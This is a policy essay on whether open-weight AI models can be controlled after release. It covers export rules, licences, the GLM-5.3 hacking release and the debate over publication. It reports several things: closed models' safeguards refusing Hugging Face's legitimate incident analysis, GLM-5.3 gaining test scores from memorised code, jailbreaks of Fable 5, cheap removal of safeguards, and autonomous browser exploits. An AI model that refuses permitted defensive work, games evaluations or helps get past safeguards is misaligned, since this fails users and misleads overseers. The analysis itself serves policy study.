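A distribution site can delete a model in minutes, but the effect depends on how many people have saved a copy and how much they want to share it. When Civitai removed its models of real people in 2025, users uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from its own page on Hugging Face. Other users posted a copy on the same site, as the model's licence allowed.

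A site can block re-uploads by comparing new files with a list of banned ones. This works on exact copies, but changing a single weight defeats a simple comparison. The site would then have to rely on names, descriptions and complaints, and a careful uploader can choose names and descriptions that reveal little.

Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content in April 2025 under pressure from payment firms, but the firm that handled its card payments still dropped it the next month. A payment firm can threaten a site's income without proving that anyone broke the law. However, it can't single out the worst uploader, and its caution may also drive out legal material. It has no influence over people who swap files for free.

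Companies that run models for others have more precise control. The law and economics blog Truth on the Market argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. They have much the same controls as the developer of a closed model. A company that only rents out computers usually sees just the customer's payment details and the amount of computing used.

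Competition between hosts makes it difficult to rely on their controls. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, found nine companies offering that model through the service OpenRouter one day after Z.ai published the weights. Almost all charged the same price. OpenRouter could ban an abuser from all nine, but the abuser could then sign up with one of the hosts directly. Even if eight of them filtered requests carefully, the abuser could use the ninth.

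Product builders mostly prevent harm to the people who use their products. The company behind a homework app can protect the children who use it, for example by switching to another model if the first turns out to have a fault. But it can't stop people who want the model for abuse, because they won't use the app.

### Use restrictions in licences

A licence lets people copy and use a model on certain conditions. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, so using the model to harass someone does not breach it. Other licences forbid particular uses. The licence for BLOOM, a 2022 language model, forbids using it for harassment or medical advice, among other things, and requires anyone who passes on the model or an altered version to impose the same restrictions.

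Such terms can bind people through contract or copyright. In 2008, a US appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* that someone who breaks the conditions of a free software licence may be infringing copyright. But that case concerned software written by people. An automated training process produces a model's weights, and it is unclear whether copyright protects them. If it doesn't, the licensor has to rely on contract, which generally binds only those who agreed to it, and someone who got the file from a stranger on a forum may never have seen the terms.

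Usually only the licensor can sue over a breach of a model's licence. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake can't enforce the licence of the model that made it, even if the image clearly breaks the terms. She needs a law that protects her directly, such as the US Take It Down Act. Since May 2026, the Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. It applies to the image itself, so she doesn't have to find out which model produced it.

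Before a licensor can sue, it also has to learn of the violation and identify the person responsible. A downloaded model has no user account to trace, and the licensor can seldom tell from a fake review or a threatening message which model generated it, let alone who ran the model.

No court appears to have ruled against anyone for breaking the ethical restrictions in an open-weight licence. Meta had a high-profile opportunity to seek such a ruling in November 2024, when Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on one of its Llama models. Meta's terms prohibited military use. The company called the use unauthorised but had no practical way to end it. The licensor also decides what counts as misuse, and days later Meta made an exception to the same rule for the US military.

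Copyright notices to websites have worked a little better. In March 2023, after the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked, Meta used one to get the software site GitHub to remove a program that downloaded them, but the weights were already spreading in other ways.

Licences probably affect large companies most, because they have lawyers to read them and a lot to lose in a lawsuit. That has some value, since a large company can misuse a model on a scale that few individuals can match.

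### The American rules before the withdrawal

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule restricting the export of some model weights. According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, companies would need a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if its training had taken more than 10^26 computing operations. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of that threshold.

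The rule would not have applied to Llama at any size, because it did not cover open-weight models, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. One reason was that nobody can control the spread of weights after publication, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out. The Commerce Department also judged at the time that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks.

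Under the exemption, a company that needed a licence to send its weights to a single customer in India could have avoided the requirement by publishing them for anyone to download.

In May 2025, just before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. A year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described a policy of non-enforcement.

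President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls the resulting review voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses may face export controls.

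The review also apparently leaves out open-weight models, although the government has published few details. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. If the exclusion works as MacCarthy describes, the newer model could avoid the review because Meta would be unable to take it back.

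### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its filters, and in one case to write code that exploited one. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from both models, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Active Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and new sessions ran on an older model, 9to5Mac reported.

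The order was meant to deny foreigners access to the models, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic could identify and ban accounts, but it could not sort them by citizenship that evening. A provider that expects such orders would have to collect its customers' nationalities in advance, which many customers would reasonably dislike.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown says the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting people use software remotely was not an export, as long as the software itself stayed where it was. Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers doubted the department already had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In July, the head of the department's export-control bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed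 the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later tested other models, and several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order took away very little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

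Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order, and anyone could download the weights from 16 June. The timing was probably a coincidence, since companies need more than a day to prepare such a release. GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best closed models at hacking, but on one public ranking for building websites, only Fable 5, which nobody could use that week, placed higher.

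The government relaxed its order in stages. On 26 June, it let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic said the filter blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and quicker warnings about serious jailbreaks.

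### The same order against downloaded weights

If the Commerce Department had wanted on 17 June to do to GLM-5.2 what it had just done to Fable 5, it could not have sent Z.ai an enforceable letter, because the company is in China. Even if Z.ai had been willing to comply, it could only have closed its own service and taken down its own download page.

| Government's aim | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GLM-5.2 after 16 June |
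|---|---|---|
| Stop everyone from using the model | Anthropic switched it off within hours | Impossible; some hosts might stop offering it |
| Let only approved organisations use it | Possible, and done for Mythos 5 after two weeks | Possible on hosts that obey, but not on private machines |
| Fix a weakness | One new filter covered all users | Each host would need its own filter, and private users could ignore it |
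| Get something in return | Anthropic promised early access and warnings | Z.ai had already given the model away |

The last row may matter most in the long run. The government got Anthropic's promises while it could still keep the company's best product off the market. A developer that has already published its weights can't bargain by offering to restrict them, though it may still care about permission for its next model.

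Closed access also made it easy for the government to act on weak evidence. One letter, written without outside review, cut off users worldwide for nearly three weeks. Nobody could have done this to people running GLM-5.2 on their own machines, and some of them probably saw that as a good reason to use it.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, describes how the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally have taken days.

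### The EU's partial exemptions

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but some open models are exempt from part of it. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence, with information about the model's design and use, doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If the developer is outside the EU, it doesn't have to appoint a representative there either. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

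These exemptions end when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds this threshold, which is a tenth of the one in the abandoned American rule. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. If the weights are public, the developer can report only the incidents that other people tell it about.

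European Commission guidelines from 2025 also define open-source licences narrowly. A licence doesn't qualify if it permits only research or requires very large companies to ask for separate permission. Llama's licence requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so it probably wouldn't qualify even for a smaller model.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though only the developer of a closed model could fully comply.

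The Act gives regulators more control over products. A company that uses a model to rank job applicants has duties towards those applicants, and using an open model does not exempt it from them. Regulators can find the company, inspect its product and order changes.

### China's position

The Chinese government says it wants both openness and control. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi next spoke about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. It can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it evidently did not consider GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

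In October, Beijing proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large language models. The draft would ban exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict exports of tools that find software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Until the list is final, companies must register certain exports in advance.

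Registration doesn't seem to have stopped publication so far. An account linked to Chinese state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights also became public that month, while the draft was still open for comment.

According to the same account, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, because the draft covered only transfers of the technology itself. This is nearly the reverse of the American position in June, when the Commerce Department restricted access to models whose weights had never left Anthropic's control, although its earlier rule on weights had exempted published weights. China's draft gives the government a say before weights go abroad, which makes more sense for preventing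 irreversible releases but also gives officials a chance to block a model for political reasons.

### Where export controls can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an article on the law and national security website Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right "chokepoints", which are things that many users need and few suppliers provide. A downloaded file isn't a chokepoint, because every copy can become a new source.

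Restricting a developer's access to advanced chips can slow it down and make its later models more expensive, but it has no effect on models that are already public. The United States put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its export blacklist in January 2025, which made it harder for the company to buy American technology. Z.ai still published GLM-5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai free GLM-5.2 tops the open-weight AI rankings on all-Huawei silicon* treats the model as proof that a Chinese company can produce a leading open-weight model on Chinese chips alone, though it adds that those chips have not caught up with Nvidia's.

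Large hosts and cloud companies could also help enforce restrictions. Lawfare reported that in July US officials considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that more than 230 technology companies and organisations joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in a letter against broad restrictions on open models. MacCarthy thinks a ban on models that have failed a safety review could be enforced through hosts and cloud companies, because people need somewhere to download the weights and somewhere to run them. In *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, Uko (2026) reports the opposite view, that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce.

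The effect of a ban depends partly on the size of the model. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it would need about 377 gigabytes of memory, or at least five data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each. The estimate in *Beyond Release* implies a price of $25,000 per processor, or about $125,000 for five. A ban on American hosts would therefore stop most individuals from using GLM-5.2 conveniently, but a criminal group could buy the processors or, if it had less money, rent them abroad.

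MacCarthy recognises that hosts outside American jurisdiction are the weak point and wants the United States and China to cooperate on narrow technical dangers, as they already do against child abuse networks. That would be difficult now. In October, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The order is at least enforceable, because a government can decide what its own staff use.

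The remaining point of control is before publication, when the developer has the only copy and its government knows whom to contact. China's registration system applies at this stage. An American equivalent might face a court challenge, because it is unclear whether model weights count as speech under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include free speech protections however the courts rule.

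## Deciding whether to publish weights

A developer with the only copy of a model can still choose not to publish it. To decide, the developer needs to know how much harm publication would add, since people can already do some of the same harm with older models, ordinary software and search engines.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. Suppose existing tools allow 40 serious misuses a year and a release raises this to 55, so the marginal risk is 15 misuses a year. An investigator might trace 30 of the 55 cases to the new model, but half of those would have happened anyway with another tool.

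"Expected" means that each possible harm counts in proportion to its probability, so the measure includes disasters that have never happened. If a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000, it adds two expected deaths a year, which a count of past cases would almost certainly miss.

Kapoor and colleagues argued for measuring marginal risk in their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They found that many warnings about open-weight models showed only that a model could help with something harmful, without comparing it with what people could already do. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if a library book explains it just as well. They also wanted assessments to cover existing defences and how easily people could strengthen them. On this basis they judged the added risk low for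 automated hacking but considerable for sexual images of real people. Their judgement on hacking predates models that can build working attacks by themselves, so an estimate of marginal risk can go out of date quickly.

A more serious objection is that small additions accumulate. If three developers each publish a model that adds 15 misuses a year, the total rises from 40 to 85. Each developer compares its model with whatever is already public, so the first reports an increase of 38%, the second 27% and the third 21%. All three figures are accurate, but the last release looks the least harmful even though misuse has more than doubled. Tse and colleagues accept this objection and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. Developers could also compare each release with misuse in a fixed year, so that the baseline doesn't rise with every new model.

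Developers also can't easily know what would happen if they withheld the weights. If a rival is certain to publish an equally capable model in four months, releasing first adds 15 misuses a year for only those four months, or five in all. That reasoning may be correct, but the rival may be reasoning the same way, in which case each developer is using the other's plans as an excuse to publish.

Harm that a release prevents counts too. If defenders used the published model to stop 20 of the 55 misuses, the total would fall to 35 and the marginal risk would be minus five. Much of the 2026 dispute over publication was about how often this happens.

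### Four dimensions and three zones

Tse and colleagues propose judging a release on four dimensions. The deployment environment is where and how people run the model, and under what oversight. The threat source is whatever could cause harm, from a user with a ready-made jailbreak to a group with as much money and skill as the developer, as well as accidents and faults in the model itself. Enabling capability is what the model can do without its safeguards. For public weights, that means what it can do after a well-resourced group has retrained it. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, which can be improved by measures such as DNA laboratories screening their orders.

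Weights are too dangerous to publish when the environment, the threats and the model's abilities together create more risk than society can absorb. There is no formula for combining these factors, so the developer has to judge. Because the environment can change, the same weights could be too dangerous to publish now but acceptable in three years, if hospitals had by then learned to install security updates within days.

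The threshold is at a lower level of ability for public weights than for a hosted model. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a capable hosted model, and its filters, refusals and bans stop all but five. If the weights are public, the other 95 can get past these controls, so the developer can limit successes to five only if the model is too weak to help most of those who try. Tse and colleagues add that a developer can't foresee who will alter a published model or what they will build it into, and so needs a wider margin for error.

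This allowance for hosted models depends on the host enforcing its rules, so a model whose owner ignores abuse, as X did with Grok for two weeks, deserves little of it. Tse and colleagues also think the threshold for open-weight models could rise over time if outsiders find and fix enough faults.

After judging the risk, the developer puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | The developer's judgement | What it should do |
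|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered copies without refusals | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow reports of problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra safeguards by the developer and by hosting sites | Restrict or stage the release, for example with vetted researchers, approved downloads or an API |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological weapons or hacking | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess |

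If a developer publishes a model's weights and later finds out that the model belongs in the red zone, the developer can only warn people and help hosts, defenders and governments respond.

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. A hosted model can stay in it for years, because its filters and identity checks keep working. If a developer means to publish the weights, vetted access only postpones the decision. Before publication, testers must have found the risk lower than the developer feared, the developer must have removed dangerous knowledge from the weights, or defenders must have repaired the software the model could attack. Otherwise, the model is as dangerous as it was before the delay.

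### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. The company had trained it specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the models Z.ai tested, only those two did better on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks.

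During the delay, selected security partners used GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. It argued that attackers and defenders should have equal access, but acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication.

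Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, as it had with GLM-5.2. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, dates the release to August, though an October EconoTimes headline suggests a later date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

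GLM-5.3 is better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and cheaper to run in private. It has 320 billion weights, less than half as many as GLM-5.2. Compressed in the same way, it should run on three data-centre processors costing about $75,000, instead of at least five costing $125,000.

Z.ai had good commercial reasons to publish. According to KrASIA, its shares rose by more than 2,000% between its January listing in Hong Kong and late June, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention. They fell 3.6% on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

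Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.ai, cite the release as an example of staged access. It was more careful than publishing on the first day. Two weeks gives partners time to find some faults in the model and Z.ai time to train it to refuse more requests, but the slow repairs in Project Glasswing suggest that it is far too short for defenders to fix much software. Under the framework's definition, a model is in the green zone only if altered copies that no longer refuse requests are also acceptable.

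### Tests after publication

On 17 September, the US government's CAISI published an assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Twelve days later, Anthropic's security researchers published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with the restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports results for GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on two tests. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On the second test, which had 100 tasks that involved taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero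 on the second test, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold.

How much risk publishing GLM-5.3 added depends on what criminals could already use, which was weaker open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and hosted models with filters. Mythos Preview is very similar to GLM-5.3, but it is the wrong baseline because criminals couldn't sign up for it. According to Vonk, someone can remove GLM-5.3's safeguards for about $1,200, while FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costs at least $14,000. The two figures cover different kinds of work, but whoever pays to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards also gets a model that no provider can monitor or switch off.

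Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious people, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too. Z.ai could have trained the model to refuse more, which would have helped against casual misuse, but an attacker with $1,200 and private hardware would still have got past the safeguards.

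Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and the report supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. The report's findings about GLM-5.3's ability are still credible, because other testers also found the model unusually strong. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, but shows a longer lag behind closed models than the comparison with Mythos Preview alone would suggest.

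Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. The model had memorised the original code of some programs, which contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no version without the flaw to compare with. High scores on tests that use well-known code may therefore exaggerate the danger of both open-weight and closed models.

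*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a more realistic test by Epoch AI. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. Epoch's team had GLM-5.3 study such fixes and attack the current version of Firefox, using only information that was public when that version came out. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, building web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer.

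Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. But preparing the experiment had cost more than $100,000, and similar attacks on Chrome failed after the team had spent about as much again. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. No provider's safeguards intervened, including those on Z.ai's own service. Epoch had described the work as a security exercise, but its actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's.

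Giving defenders better tools may not make everyone safer, because every repair they publish can also show attackers where the flaw was. Software companies have to deliver updates faster than an attacker with an open-weight model can study them, and Firefox's weekly updates would not have been fast enough. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

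### Evidence of actual harm

If GLM-5.3 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, publishing its weights tested what would have happened if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview. In an October article, "The cyber risk discourse is broken", the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the result so far was reassuring, because there was little public evidence that much had changed more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Lambert thought an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have been bad and led to more security incidents, but that it would have accelerated an existing trend rather than caused a sudden jump. Events could disprove predictions of crippling attacks on digital infrastructure, and Lambert expected that they would.

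Reports of critical software flaws then surged, in what some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument, "but I'm nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, at great expense. Lambert has a professional stake in the question, having worked for Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, which both support open models, but was unusually willing to revisit the prediction in public.

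The news got worse in November. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and breaches at the password manager 1Password and several AI companies, all within a few weeks. These incidents don't show what GLM-5.3 contributed. Reports of flaws can increase because defenders are searching harder, and hackers were stealing cryptocurrency long before AI could help them. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but Axios, which reported the finding, didn't say which model the agents ran on.

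The lack of cases traced to GLM-5.3 isn't very reassuring either, since investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private computer. A collapse of power grids or banks would have been obvious, so Lambert's argument is fairly strong against the most alarming predictions. It is much weaker against the possibility that GLM-5.3 caused, say, a 20% rise in successful attacks, a substantial marginal risk that nobody yet has the data to detect.

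The next release would also be compared with a higher baseline. Epoch's team noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. If Moonshot compared the new model only with GLM-5.3, the marginal risk could look small, even though in April hardly anyone outside Anthropic and its partners had access to a model that good at hacking.

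### The dispute over publication

The argument began in July, when the debut of Kimi K3 prompted technology companies to sign an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the signatories.

They argued that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and give customers more control. They also argued that broad access makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said in 2025 that people who want AI to be safe should develop it in the open, where others can check it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* sums up another common argument as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", meaning that criminals will get open-weight models whatever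 the law says, so honest people should have them for defence.

Many of the signatories would profit from more open-weight models. Nvidia sells the processors that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Hugging Face distributes the files. Willison noticed that the letter also defended distillation as a normal technique, which suits companies that build on other developers' models. The signatories may still be right about security, but few of them would pay for the damage if they were wrong.

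OpenAI's position is harder to summarise. Days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as critical of open-weight models. OpenAI then signed the letter. In August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available. A company can consistently oppose a general ban and still worry about particular models, but OpenAI also has interests on both sides, because it sells closed models and has published gpt-oss.

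Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign. In a July post for Anthropic, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead wanted tighter controls on advanced chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and startups, would be exempt.

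Amodei disagreed with the letter most clearly about who benefits from broad access. In biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years at best. Software is more favourable because one update can protect millions of people within days. Amodei's view is convincing for biology, but the answer may differ in other fields, so it makes sense to test each dangerous ability separately.

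The proposed tests would affect open and closed models unequally, though. If a closed model failed, its developer could add filters or vet customers and still sell it. A developer that wanted to publish its weights might have no comparable remedy and would have to keep them private. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Anthropic would benefit from such protection, and from limits on Chinese companies' chips and on distillation. But if open weights are harder to control, a fair test will fail more open models than closed ones. An independent body could reduce the conflict of interest by setting the pass marks before it sees the results.

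Testing would also have to cover developers outside the United States. Amodei recognises this and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological attacks, since it would suffer from them too. Such cooperation seems more realistic than an agreement on hacking, which governments do themselves.

Tiered release is a compromise between publishing immediately and never publishing. Tse and colleagues argue that vetted access and approved downloads keep many of the benefits of openness, including outside scrutiny, without the full risk of unrestricted weights. Most developers would do better to consider which form of release to choose, not just whether to release. The drawback, as with Project Glasswing, is that many defenders have to wait, and in a staged release of weights they get the model on the same day as the attackers.

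Some critics argue that restriction can make people less safe. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that limited releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. Efforts to keep models from criminals could also take money and political attention away from improving weak computer systems. A June article on Lawfare calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

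The trouble Hugging Face had in July with the safeguards on closed models supports part of this argument. The claim about resources is less certain. Restricting a model costs a government little compared with replacing old hospital software, and Project Glasswing combined restriction with repairs. But restriction becomes harmful if officials treat it as a substitute for repairs. GLM-5.3 came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and anyone who had relied on the restriction during that time was no better protected by the end.

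### Questions for a claim that assumes a closed model

Suppose a company says that selling a model with strong hacking skills is ethical because only vetted defenders can use it. A company could make a similar claim about an image generator that refuses to undress people, or a chatbot that won't discuss biological weapons. These claims all assume that the company controls every copy of the model, and a reader can test that assumption by asking five questions.

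1. Who holds copies of the weights? The answer should include outside hosts, contractors and staff laptops as well as the company's own data centres. If a partner with looser rules has a copy, the company's rules don't describe everything the model may do.

2. Which controls would fail if the weights leaked? If no important control would remain, the ethical claim is only as good as the company's security, and the company should be willing to say what kind of attacker that security can stop.

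3. Who checks the owner? A company can control every copy and still allow abuse, as X did. It matters what access the outside testers had, who chose them, and whether they could publish their findings without the company's approval.

4. When will comparable weights be public? The company should give an estimate in months for the particular ability it is restricting, because a model can be far ahead in biology and only slightly ahead in hacking. For sexual images of real people the answer is that they already are. An estimate also needs a date for review, since one release by another developer can make it wrong overnight.

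5. What is the plan for that day? A company that restricts a model to give defenders time should be able to say what they are doing with it and who is paying for the work. It should also decide in advance which restrictions to keep. A filter that stops a homework app from giving children dangerous instructions is still useful after a rival publishes its weights. A filter that keeps a hospital's security team from studying an attack may by then be a burden only to the hospital, because the attackers are using something else.
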